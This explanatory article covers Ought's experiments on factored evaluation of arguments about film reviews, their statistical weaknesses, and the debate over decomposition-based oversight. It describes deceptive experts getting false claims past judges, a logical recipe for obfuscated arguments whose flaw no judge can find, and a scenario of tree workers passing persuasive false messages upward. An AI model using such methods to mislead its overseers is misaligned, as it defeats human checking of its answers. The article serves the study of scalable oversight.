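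In June 2019 Stuhlmüller said that it had taken roughly six months of experimenting to arrive at the setup Ought was then using. He hoped to get "relatively conclusive evidence" over the next year or so on whether the scheme could work for limited sets of questions. By October Ought had changed its approach. Its staff would now design strategies that they expected to work beyond reading questions, and test how well people carried them out. They would start with trees of a single layer and add more layers only once the first was reliable. Ought also set up a review board of ten academics, from universities including Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley, to advise on its experiments.

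Starting with single layers makes sense given the induction, since a method that fails with one layer of subquestions can't be trusted with three. It also makes each test much cheaper, because a single layer has at most seven questions. But Ought had little time left for the plan, because it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of that year.

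## Checking arguments about film reviews one step at a time

In the last factored evaluation experiment that Ought published, the experts wrote a complete argument before judging began, as in Saunders's Factored Justification. The judges only had to check the argument and no longer had to invent questions.

Ought described the study in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020. Each judge saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the rest of the argument. According to Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the purpose was to learn whether IDA, debate and related approaches are viable. If people can tell good arguments from bad ones in this way, a group could properly check an argument far longer than any one person could read.

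### A claim, its support and its rebuttals

For each trial, Ought picked a random review from a set it called Roger Ebert reviews, though the American film critic did not write all of them. A staff member acting as the expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it. The claim had to be clear-cut, meaning the expert judged it at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be true. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

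The expert then built a claim tree, an argument that supports the root claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Experts did this for both true and false claims. An expert arguing for a claim they knew was false had much the same job as the malicious expert in the 2019 game.

A different expert, who had also read the review, wrote the rebuttals, which were quotations meant to show that the review did not support a claim or that the supporting quotations were misleading out of context. The rebutter could not add any explanation, and this restriction caused several of the failures described below.

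Ought prepared every claim tree at three depths.

| Depth | What the argument contains | Steps to judge | What one judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root claim alone | 1 | The root claim |
| 1 | The root claim, supporting quotations and rebuttal quotations | 1 | The root claim, 200 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal |
| 2 | The root claim, subclaims, quotations for each subclaim, and rebuttals | 4.2 on average | Either the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, or one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals |

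Ought estimated that a full review was about 5,000 characters long, so a judge at depth 1 saw at most 8% of it, and half of that came from someone arguing the other side.

At depth 2, the judge of the root claim had to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the root claim then was. Other judges each saw one subclaim and its quotations and assessed whether the subclaim was true. Every judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and wrote a short explanation. The largest trees in the experiment had four subclaims and therefore five steps.

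Ought saw this division as the main difference from the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge of a debate normally sees the whole exchange and can notice when a late statement contradicts an early one. In a claim tree, each judge is supposed to see only one step, so a contradiction between two branches is noticed only if the rebutter quotes it. But a claim tree can add branches without giving anyone more to read, while a debate has to stay short enough for one judge to follow.

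The isolation was imperfect because Ought had a limited pool of participants, and many of them rated more than one step of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid assigning people to trees they had already seen. It also asked participants whether earlier steps had given them extra information, and excluded the ratings of those who said yes. Nobody worked on both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions depend partly on participants noticing when something they read earlier affects their judgement, which people don't always do.

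### Turning many ratings into one verdict

At least four people rated each step. For the 2019 game, Ought had considered combining several people's answers by a vote. Judges now gave probabilities, so Ought used a percentile of those instead.

Ought's own example has four judges who rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Sorted from lowest to highest, the four ratings have three gaps between them, and the 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along. A quarter of three gaps is three quarters of the first gap:

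10% + 0.75 × (20% − 10%) = 17.5%

Ought then compared the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, this step fails. Taking the 50th percentile instead would give 25%, and the step would still fail.

The percentile determines how much weight skeptical judges get. At the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold, a step passes only if roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%. Ought had reason to be this cautious because the judges tended to believe what they read. Most steps received an average rating above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false, so averaging the ratings would have let more false claims through.

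Finally, the decision rule required that a tree pass only if all its steps passed, which Ought called "weakest-link" semantics. This makes sense when every step of an argument is necessary, since one bad step then leaves the conclusion unsupported. It also suited Ought because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one.

The rule rejects more sound arguments as the tree grows. Suppose that each step in a sound argument has an 85% chance of passing, independent of the other steps. At depth 2, where trees average 4.2 steps, the chance that every step passes is 0.85 to the power 4.2, or about 50%, so the judges would reject about half of the true claims. The table below extends this calculation to deeper trees, assuming three subclaims under every claim, which is close to Ought's average of 3.2.

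| Depth | Steps | Chance that a sound tree passes at 85% per step | Pass rate per step needed for 85% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 4 | 52% | 96% |
| 3 | 13 | 12% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 121 | about 3 in a billion | 99.9% |

The table includes depth 5 because Ought hoped that trees of that depth would eventually settle a wider range of claims than trees of depth 2. Under the weakest-link rule, this could happen only if judges almost never doubted a sound step. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats doubts as independent. In practice they tend to cluster in the same trees, and a tree fails whether judges doubt one step or three.

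The rule can also be too lenient. If judges rate each of five steps at 80%, all five pass a 50% threshold. But if we take those ratings at face value and again assume independence, the chance that all five steps hold is only 33%. The root claim might still be true for other reasons, but the argument for it more likely than not contains a step that fails. A rule that multiplied the ratings together would catch this, though it would be even stricter with long arguments.

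### Slightly better than always saying no

Ought built 51 claim trees about 51 reviews and kept the 49 in which every step had at least four ratings. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones, according to the expert who wrote them.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Ratings | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Ratings per step | 16.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The ratings add up to 2,722. Ought reported 18.86 ratings per step for depth 0, but 826 ratings over 49 steps is 16.86, so 18.86 is probably a typo.

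Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their results showed that the claims could not be guessed from general knowledge. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When Ought made participants choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Random guessing would produce 20 or fewer correct answers about one time in twelve, so there is no reason to think that the claims were systematically misleading.

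Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct). For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The last row of the table is not from Ought and shows the results of rejecting every claim without reading anything.

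| | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Always "false" | – | – | 0 | 24 | 0 | 25 | – | 0 | 0.51 |

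At depth 2, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. This high precision with low recall may be acceptable if a wrongly rejected claim only means that someone has to look for a better argument, but it is a poor result if people need an answer to most of their questions.

Accuracy overstates performance here. Of the 34 correct verdicts at depth 2, 24 were rejections of false claims, and always answering "false" would have produced 25 correct verdicts. The gain over that strategy, which equals the number of true claims accepted minus the number of false claims accepted, was two trees at depth 0, seven at depth 1 and nine at depth 2.

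The rows also cover different sets of trees. Ought stated that it restricted the analysis to 49 trees, and the counts for depth 2 add up to 49, but those for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. The first two rows apparently include the two trees Ought dropped, one with a true root claim and one with a false one. Without them, accuracy at depth 1 would be between 63% and 67%, so the overall picture would not change.

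### Choosing the settings after seeing the ratings

The larger problem with these figures is that Ought picked the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on past work, but judged that the setup had changed too much for the comparison to be useful.

If both settings take whole-number values, there are about 10,000 combinations to try at each depth and only about 50 trees to try them on. The best combination will usually fit chance features of those 50 trees, so it will look better than it would on new ones. At depth 0, for example, the judges saw no evidence, yet the search found a combination with perfect precision and 55% accuracy. The best settings also differ widely between depths. At depth 1 they were the 30th percentile and a high threshold, and at depth 2 the 1st percentile and a low one.

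Depths 1 and 2 gained more over the always-"false" strategy than depth 0, which suggests that the judges got some real information from the evidence. The depth-2 result would have been strong if Ought had fixed the setting in advance, because someone who accepted 11 of the 49 trees at random would get 10 or more true ones only about 0.2% of the time. But that probability applies to a setting chosen beforehand, and nobody can say how much higher it should be for the best of thousands of settings.

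Ought stressed how much the results depended on the settings. It published three examples at depth 2. The counts in the table below are calculated from Ought's percentages.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
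| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 25th percentile with a 50% threshold is probably the closest to what someone would choose without seeing the ratings, since it requires a clear majority of judges to think a step more likely than not. It gives 29 correct verdicts out of 49. Random guessing would do at least as well about 13% of the time, so this setting alone is weak evidence that the method works. Ought described settings with high precision and accuracy as sparse.

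Ought also studied the mistakes made at this middle setting and counted nine accepted false claims. The published precision of 0.60 implies eight, because 12 true claims out of 21 accepted would give 0.57. The difference could come from a tree whose weakest step had a combined rating of exactly 50%, if one count treated it as a pass and the other as a fail.

The setting that did best at depth 2 was the 1st percentile. With seven or eight ratings per step, this is almost the same as the lowest rating, so ensembling at this setting amounts to rejecting a claim if any one judge rates any step below about 23%. An average tree had about 32 ratings, any one of which could be low enough to reject the claim.

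This protects well against a false claim that fools most judges, because one judge who recognizes that it is false is enough to reject it. But a careless judge can also reject a true claim by giving a low rating to a sound step. Independent errors of this kind in less than 3% of ratings would be enough to explain why only 10 of the 24 true claims passed.

The veto also becomes stricter as more people take part. If 5% of the ratings of a sound step are stray low ones, the chance of at least one low rating is about 19% with four judges and about 46% with twelve. Ought did not keep the number of ratings per step constant, so it held trees with more ratings to a higher standard.

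Reading the same data another way gives a similar accuracy but the opposite kind of mistake. Ought plotted the 25th percentile for every step and found that nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim. Rejecting only those ten trees would give an accuracy of 65%, but the judges would accept 16 of the 25 false claims along with 23 of the 24 true ones, for a precision of 59%. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether judges are too trusting or too suspicious.

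This instability arose because judges disagreed, often giving the same step widely different ratings even though they had all seen the same few hundred characters. For some true claims, nearly all judges gave high ratings, but no false claim drew similar agreement on low ratings. The experts who wrote the false claims also considered them more obviously false than the judges did. This would be expected if the supporting quotations were well chosen, since the expert had read the whole review and picked the few sentences that seemed to support the claim.

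### False claims that looked sound

Ought reviewed the method's mistakes at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. Nine false claims had passed. In eight cases, judges overlooked that some part of the claim had no evidence behind it, and in eight, individual steps were too complicated. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three of the nine, and badly chosen rebuttals to two. In three cases, Ought decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false.

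One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and the film as being about "slumming brats". A reader who has only these quotations would reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. No short passage states this directly, but several remarks in the review make it clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

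Ought expressed the pattern with probabilities. Write *S* for the false claim, *q* for the supporting quotation and *t* for the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

In terms of odds, the claim goes from at least 1.5 to 1 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against. The rest of the review therefore has to count against the claim by a factor of at least 13.5. If that weight is spread evenly over five separate remarks, each is worth a factor of about 1.7. A rebutter who has room for only one of them would lower the judge's estimate from 60% to about 47%, when a reader of the whole review would put it below 10%. (The five remarks are an illustration, but the 0.6 and 0.1 are Ought's.)

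Ought noted that in some cases the rebutter was limited to quoting 200 characters when about 300 would have been enough. In others, the relevant context was scattered throughout the review, so no realistic limit on a single quotation would have helped.

The other example was a claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed around the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

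- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The argument reads well, and the judges accepted it, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was glad the *political statement* was spreading, as opposed to the film in general. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic take on history. The root claim would be false even if all four subclaims were true, so checking the subclaims more carefully would not have helped. The judge of the root step had to notice that the argument moved from the film to one aspect of it.

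The rebutter could see the problem but could respond only with quotations, which can contradict a claim but can't explain that evidence is missing. A sentence such as "none of this shows that the reviewer liked the politics" would probably have exposed the gap. In the 2019 game, a suspicious judge could have asked what exactly the reviewer was glad about. Because the whole argument was written in advance, judges didn't have to think of questions, but they also couldn't ask one when something seemed wrong.

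Both examples bear on whether the steps were small enough, since factored cognition is supposed to give each worker an easy task. Ought admitted that many steps still required judges to weigh a rebuttal against the evidence or consider the subtle implications of a phrase. A depth-2 tree reduces how much a judge has to read, but judging whether four subclaims together establish a fifth can be about as hard as judging a short essay.

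### True claims that judges rejected

At the same setting, the group rejected 12 true claims. Ought blamed eight of these rejections at least partly on the experts who had built the trees. They had written vague claims, chosen subclaims more specific than the evidence allowed, or not provided clear enough support. These mistakes are weak evidence about whether the judging method works, since a better argument for the same claim might have passed.

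In six of the 12, the more fundamental problem was that the evidence in the review was indirect. Ought quoted a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one indignity after another until she snaps. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger spoil the plot of the novel she is reading. No single sentence reveals much about the quality of the film, but the whole paragraph is plainly favourable. An expert who can quote only 200 characters can use the truck or the novel, but a judge who sees only that will not learn what the reviewer thought of the film.

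Ought expected larger trees to help. An expert could add a subclaim that the reviewer describes Ruth's troubles with sympathy, and support it with a quotation for each incident. This would probably work better than a single quotation, but under the weakest-link rule each added step would give the judges another chance to reject a true claim. The review conveys its praise through tone, so a judge would still have to decide whether a sympathetic description of a character amounts to praise for the film.

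Ought also found that the truth of the root claim was ambiguous in five of these 12 cases. Counting the three accepted claims that were "not necessarily false", Ought doubted the labels of eight of the 49 trees. Each label rested on the opinion of the one expert who had written the claim. Ought found the doubtful labels while examining the group's mistakes, so there may be others among the trees on which the judges and the expert agreed. Removing only the eight would raise the accuracy unfairly, because it would remove errors but keep every lucky success.

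### Whether a second layer helped

Ought wanted to show that accuracy rises with depth while each judge still sees only one step. This would be the main evidence for factored evaluation, because if the approach works no better with subclaims than without them, there is little reason to expect trees of depth 5 to help.

The experiment did not show that accuracy improved with depth. Accuracy was 65% at depth 1 (33 of 51 verdicts correct) and 69% at depth 2 (34 of 49). With so few trees, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, before allowing for the fitted settings. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a true difference of four points would require more than 2,000 claims at each depth, if each depth used different claims. Ought used the same claims at both depths, which lowers that number, but probably not to 49.

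The comparison also slightly favoured depth 2. A judge of a root claim at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, while every judge at depth 1 saw 200 of each. The real advantage was smaller, because part of the extra text was standard wording that gave the judge no new information. Even so, Ought did not see much difference between the depths. It suggested that one and two layers may be too close together, and that a later experiment should compare depth 1 with something deeper.

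Ought had wanted to make depth-1 claim trees, which have a single layer, reliable before adding more layers, but had not yet managed it. The depth-2 result would therefore have been hard to interpret whatever it was. If a judge often misjudges one claim with a few quotations, adding a second layer mostly shows how the same mistakes combine.

### Flaws and proposed remedies

The study had weaknesses that could have made the task easier or harder than it should have been. Ought listed many of them in an appendix and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously.

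The same person wrote each claim and its supporting tree, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best. These people worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose. The claims also had to stay close to the text, because small trees can't support long chains of inference. The results may therefore be weak evidence about claims that need several steps of interpretation. Ought was somewhat reassured by the mixed results, which suggested that it had not happened to choose an especially convenient set of claims. That is reasonable, but claims can be difficult for judges and still be unrepresentative.

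Ought pointed out that untrained experts may also be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If so, judges rejected false claims partly because the arguments for them were clumsy, and a more skilful deceiver would get more of them accepted. Experts had no stated reward for getting a false claim accepted, and the study provides no way to measure how their arguments compared with the best possible ones. The precision of 0.91 is therefore specific to these experts.

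Ought changed the instructions to judges slightly while it was collecting ratings, as participants gave feedback. It did not think the changes meaningfully affected the results. It planned to fix more of the design in advance next time, including the settings and the number of ratings per step.

Ought proposed remedies for most of the problems it found. The last column of the table, which assesses what each remedy would involve, does not come from Ought.

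| Problem | Ought's proposal | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutters could only quote | Let a rebuttal be a claim, with its own quotations and a rebuttal of its own | Judges would have to check the rebuttals too, since a dishonest rebutter could attack a true claim |
| Steps were too complicated | Simplify each step, and give participants more practice and feedback | Larger trees, in which more steps can fail |
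| Evidence was indirect | Build deeper trees | The same growth in steps |
| Root claims were doubtful | Have several people review a claim before anyone builds a tree | More work by people who have read the whole review |
| Judges disagreed | Make the task clearer, perhaps starting with arguments about arithmetic | Less evidence about open-ended questions |
| Judges saw several steps of a tree | Recruit a larger pool of participants | More people to train |

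Letting rebutters make claims looks like the most useful of these. It deals directly with the China example and would let a rebutter summarise the scattered remarks about the activists' ages. A judge would need to check the summary but could do so one remark at a time, which is the kind of work the method is meant for. The weakest-link rule would also have to change. If rebuttals can be wrong, the group needs a way to decide that one has failed, and a single low rating can no longer determine the result.

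Unless the decision rule combined the steps differently, the proposed deeper trees and simpler steps would increase precision but also cause even more true claims to be rejected. Ought did not discuss how to resolve this conflict.

Starting with arithmetic would help separate the method's problems from those of film criticism. Shah thought it quite plausible that the low accuracy was specific to film reviews and that questions with clearer answers would go better. *AI safety via debate* gives slight support for this. In its experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy was 88.9%, against 59.4% without the debate. But that judge was a program and the right answer was not in doubt, whereas Ought's judges were people who had to interpret a critic's prose.

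Ought had not tried any of these remedies when it published them, and said it could not be confident they would work. By then it had already ended its factored evaluation experiments.

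## What supporters and critics take the results to show

Ought never got a decomposition method to work reliably, and the people who followed the project disagreed about what that meant. Some thought the experiments had served their purpose by finding obstacles early. Others thought the experiments had only confirmed what anyone with work experience could have predicted, or that testing a few dozen people could never have settled the question.

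### Christiano's case for the experiments

Paul Christiano set out the favourable view in July 2019, when Ought's main project was the game with an honest and a malicious expert. He sat on Ought's board, and Ought was the main AI safety project he donated to.

Christiano's argument starts from the way training pushes a machine learning system towards a high score on something measurable. At best, the system then behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that score. If a judge can't tell a good answer from a plausible one, the expert has no reason to reveal what they know. Human experts can stand in for such systems now. He wanted factored evaluation to work well at scale before any AI system was capable enough to take part, and he expected to revise the scheme substantially or even reject it along the way. A failure in 2019 would do far less harm than one in a later trial with powerful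 systems.

Christiano also thought the problem was worth solving apart from AI safety. It is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants work out how to get what they want, because only the ratings are available immediately. He was more confident that this was a real problem than that the current understanding of AI alignment was correct, although he would not have made it his top priority without the connection to AI.

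A commenter objected that getting experts to reveal what they know is central to designing almost any institution, so economists must already have studied it. Christiano replied that economists usually assume somebody eventually sees the outcome, at least in part or at some cost, as when a firm finds out whether it made money. He knew of no economic work on cases without any such ground truth, apart from negative results that justify leaving those cases out. He thought working institutions rely on at least one of three things: trusted experts, a trusted person who can follow an expert's reasoning once it is explained, or a way to monitor results. He expected all three to fail with powerful AI.

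Ought's game reproduced this situation only for the judge. Anyone else could read the full review and see who had lied, which allowed Ought to score the method. An ordinary employer would have had somebody read a few reviews and dismissed the liars. The experiments therefore bear on Christiano's problem only because the rules kept the judge from reading the full review.

Christiano counted a game as a failure if the malicious expert got a wrong answer accepted at the top of the tree. He expected to find obstacles, so a few failures would not have changed his mind, but malicious wins that no new strategy could prevent should have. He set no number or deadline. An existing institution that gets honest work without trusted experts, understandable reasoning or visible results would have vindicated the commenter, but nobody in the exchange named one.

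### Wentworth's criticism

In a 2022 essay, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Ought had tested something whose answer was already obvious. He described the essay as a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

Wentworth's main evidence from Ought was Relay, the programming experiment in which players solved four of forty problems. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually, the participant said, one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account.

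It matches the long chains, but not the Prize Strings relay, whose three players built on each other's work. If the participant's story is right, Relay's successes are even weaker evidence for decomposition than the count suggests, because some were one person's work. Wentworth also remembered Christiano telling him about the experiment in the summer of 2019, before it took place. But Relay had ended the previous November, so any prediction he made then must have been about Ought's later work.

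He argued mostly from the example of ordinary organisations. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but that bureaucracies perform badly because coordination and clear interfaces between people's work are scarce. He guessed that faith in decomposition is most common among people who have never worked in a company with more than a dozen employees.

Wentworth extended this to "sandwiching", a kind of experiment proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a non-expert works with a knowledgeable model and tries to match a human expert. He compared the non-expert and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better one. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries and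 have found no general solution. One commenter replied that sandwiching is a way to assess safety techniques, and that splitting up the problem is only one of several such techniques.

Wentworth accepted that some work can be divided well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But he argued that an alignment strategy built on decomposition has to split up nearly every problem it meets, including all the subproblems, and that a single one people can't split could ruin the result. By this standard, no number of solved exam questions would have persuaded him. Ought would have needed groups that reliably solved problems nobody had picked for being easy to divide. He still thought it good that Ought had run the test, and said a working method would be extremely valuable.

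Ought's staff barely addressed the substance of Wentworth's essay in their replies. Stuhlmüller objected to its form, since a one-sided essay leaves other people to correct its errors, and thought it would be more cooperative to work out a considered view first. Wentworth accepted the criticism but said he would never have written the essay if he had needed to do that first. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, expected "an endless and uninteresting game" of trading examples for and against factorisation. She wanted to discuss how the field should change its views in response to results, and asked what preregistration (fixing the analysis before seeing the data) would look like in alignment research. Her question also applies to Ought, which chose the settings for its film review study after seeing the ratings.

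Wentworth answered that everyday examples supply far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. Wentworth is right about the quantity, but a company differs from Ought's trees in many ways, so its failures don't show which difference matters.

### Whether companies are a fair comparison

Although Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH, he and Rohin Shah argued in the comments that IDA would avoid some causes of bureaucratic failure. The last column below is an inference from their arguments.

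| Claimed difference from a company | Wentworth's answer | Result with people that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| All workers want the same thing (Dai, Shah) | Startups of about 20 people, with little scheming over credit, still have coordination problems | Groups with a common goal do much better than groups with mixed motives |
| One protocol serves every copy of a model, while each new employee needs training (Shah) | He accepted this, and thought that testing it on people should be a high priority | Groups drilled in one protocol approach the speed of a person working alone |
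| A tree can be vastly larger than any organisation (Shah) | Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow | Accuracy rises with each added layer |

The Mosaic volunteers shared a goal and still took far longer than one person, which supports Wentworth's position in the first row, although they were also learning new software. No group practised one protocol long enough to test the second row. The film review study tested the third, but accuracy was too similar with one layer and with two to settle the question.

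Wentworth also described a danger that would appear only in large trees. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a persuasive argument attached. Other workers may pass the message up because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, workers would send many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top even if every worker meant well. A trial with ten participants would be unlikely to produce this, so small trees can make decomposition look both less capable and safer than it is.

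Shah had expected Relay to go badly too. Before anyone had played, he guessed that a puzzle about cubes would take over 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take him alone. He estimated that this would be more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, over five times the total work in the experiment. He also thought it plausible that on an easier problem the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer, much as Wentworth's informant described.

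Relay's failure was therefore only weak evidence for Wentworth's view over Shah's, and only a surprising success would have changed either man's view much. If Wentworth had given failure a 95% chance and Shah 80% (invented figures), a failure would favour Wentworth's view by odds of only 1.2 to 1, while a success would have favoured Shah's by 4 to 1.

### Whether tests with people could be decisive

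Shah had discussed this in the comments on a series of posts by Rafael Harth, who was studying factored cognition mathematically. Harth wrote that debate requires only that a good breakdown of the correct answer exist, because a debater can supply it, whereas in HCH the workers must also find the breakdown themselves. He was moderately optimistic about debate but doubted that HCH workers could do this, since people improve their concepts and their ways of dividing problems as they learn, and workers in a tree have little chance to learn.

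Shah was less pessimistic about HCH because it would be so large. If each worker has two assistants, a tree with 99 levels below the top worker contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers, or about 10³⁰. With perfect distillation, IDA would approximate that tree in 99 rounds of training, though Shah thought it might take perhaps a hundred times as many in practice. At that scale, he thought, workers could solve problems by methods closer to brute force than to anything a person does. The biggest tree Ought described in its 2019 update had 43 questions, fewer than the 63 workers in a two-assistant tree with five levels below the top.

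Harth then asked whether IDA might work even though nobody could ever show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah agreed that it might. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve such an exercise without further tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected it either, which was why it had talked from early on about automation and reusing stored answers. In his view, Ought had chosen experiments whose success would support a safety case, rather than ones whose failure would show that factored cognition could not work.

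This fairly describes the SAT sessions and Relay, whose workers had little practice with the method and no automation to help them. But if only a tree of 10³⁰ workers can refute the hypothesis, no experiment with people can, and its supporters need some other reason to believe it.

A small experiment can still count against the method if it tests a part that every large tree would need. The film review study came close to such a test. Its judges often disagreed about a single claim with a few quotations, and neither automation nor extra layers would make that step easier. But the poor results could have come from badly chosen claims, or from rebuttals that consisted only of quotations. If trained judges still failed at single steps after Ought had fixed those faults, Shah's point about size would do little to defend the method. Conversely, near-perfect single steps and steady gains over several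 layers would have answered much of Wentworth's case without a tree of astronomical size.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The strongest negative result from experiments with people came from OpenAI, where Elizabeth Barnes, who had given Ought feedback, worked with Christiano on debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers an earlier stage of the project and describes its aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. William Saunders, who had led machine learning projects at Ought, built the web interface for the later debates.

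In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who could not solve them. The judges were often inattentive at first, so the researchers screened them. They accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Several of the problems the debate researchers fixed resemble Ought's. Debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, like the film review claim about the Chinese ban. The researchers added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so the honest debater could attack the inference. When a debater changed what an ambiguous statement meant, the rules let the opponent question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

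One problem had no fix. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which both sides knew that the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that nobody can settle and asserts two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

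Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim *F* with two assertions, that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*, where nobody knows whether *A* is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is false, it is the first, and if *A* is true, it is the second, because *F* is false. The honest debater can't say which one to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checked 100 at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

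The method is looser in ordinary language. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same physics problems were also long. Two had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any of many steps could have invalidated the whole argument. To side with the honest debater at the final steps, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. So whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says must contain an error.

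The researchers concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic" and that the problem might also be an important limit on IDA. Debate might still verify arguments that are too long for a person to follow, but only if they are small compared with the amount of computation used in training. This result with human participants changed the mind of one of decomposition's main supporters by revealing a specific strategy that wins for the wrong side, something a low success rate like Relay's could not reveal.

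### Whether Ought's trees would have met the same problem

Ought's published trees probably did not contain obfuscated arguments of this kind. Both experts had read the same short text, so an honest expert could usually look up what was wrong with a false claim. In the Chinese ban example, the rebutter could see the gap, and only the rules on rebuttals kept them from explaining it.

Ought's choice of subject matter did more than its method to protect the experiments from flaws that an honest expert couldn't locate. If the experts had argued about laser eye surgery, an honest one might have been sure that the other's case was wrong without knowing which of dozens of claims to attack. Most Interesting Branch, the version of the game that explores a single path, would then have been especially vulnerable. If a full three-level tree had one flaw among its 216 lowest questions, an honest expert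 guessing the path would find it less than 0.5% of the time. Judging the whole tree would expose the flaw but require the 259 judges that the single-path version was meant to avoid.

Trees that produce answers have a related problem. According to a comment on Barnes and Christiano's report, a decomposition for IDA may include questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a tree from a good one without working through all of it. Relay had already produced something similar by accident on the blancmange problem, though no one was trying to hide the error there, and a patient programmer could have traced it.

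### A protocol that does not require finding the flaw

In May 2025, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, a research plan from Britain's AI Security Institute, listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needed. The next month, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a theoretical one. The older form of debate required the honest debater to point to the mistake, but in this version one debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is.

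The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the scoring in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In round *k*, the judge checks whether the new estimates fit the estimator's earlier figure for the parent claim. The prover gains *r*ᵏ if they are off in the direction it named, loses *r*ᵏ if they are not, and gets nothing if it said the figure was about right. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Because *r* is greater than 2, each round is worth more points than all the earlier rounds combined, so an honest prover who finally catches a lying estimator ends with a net gain.

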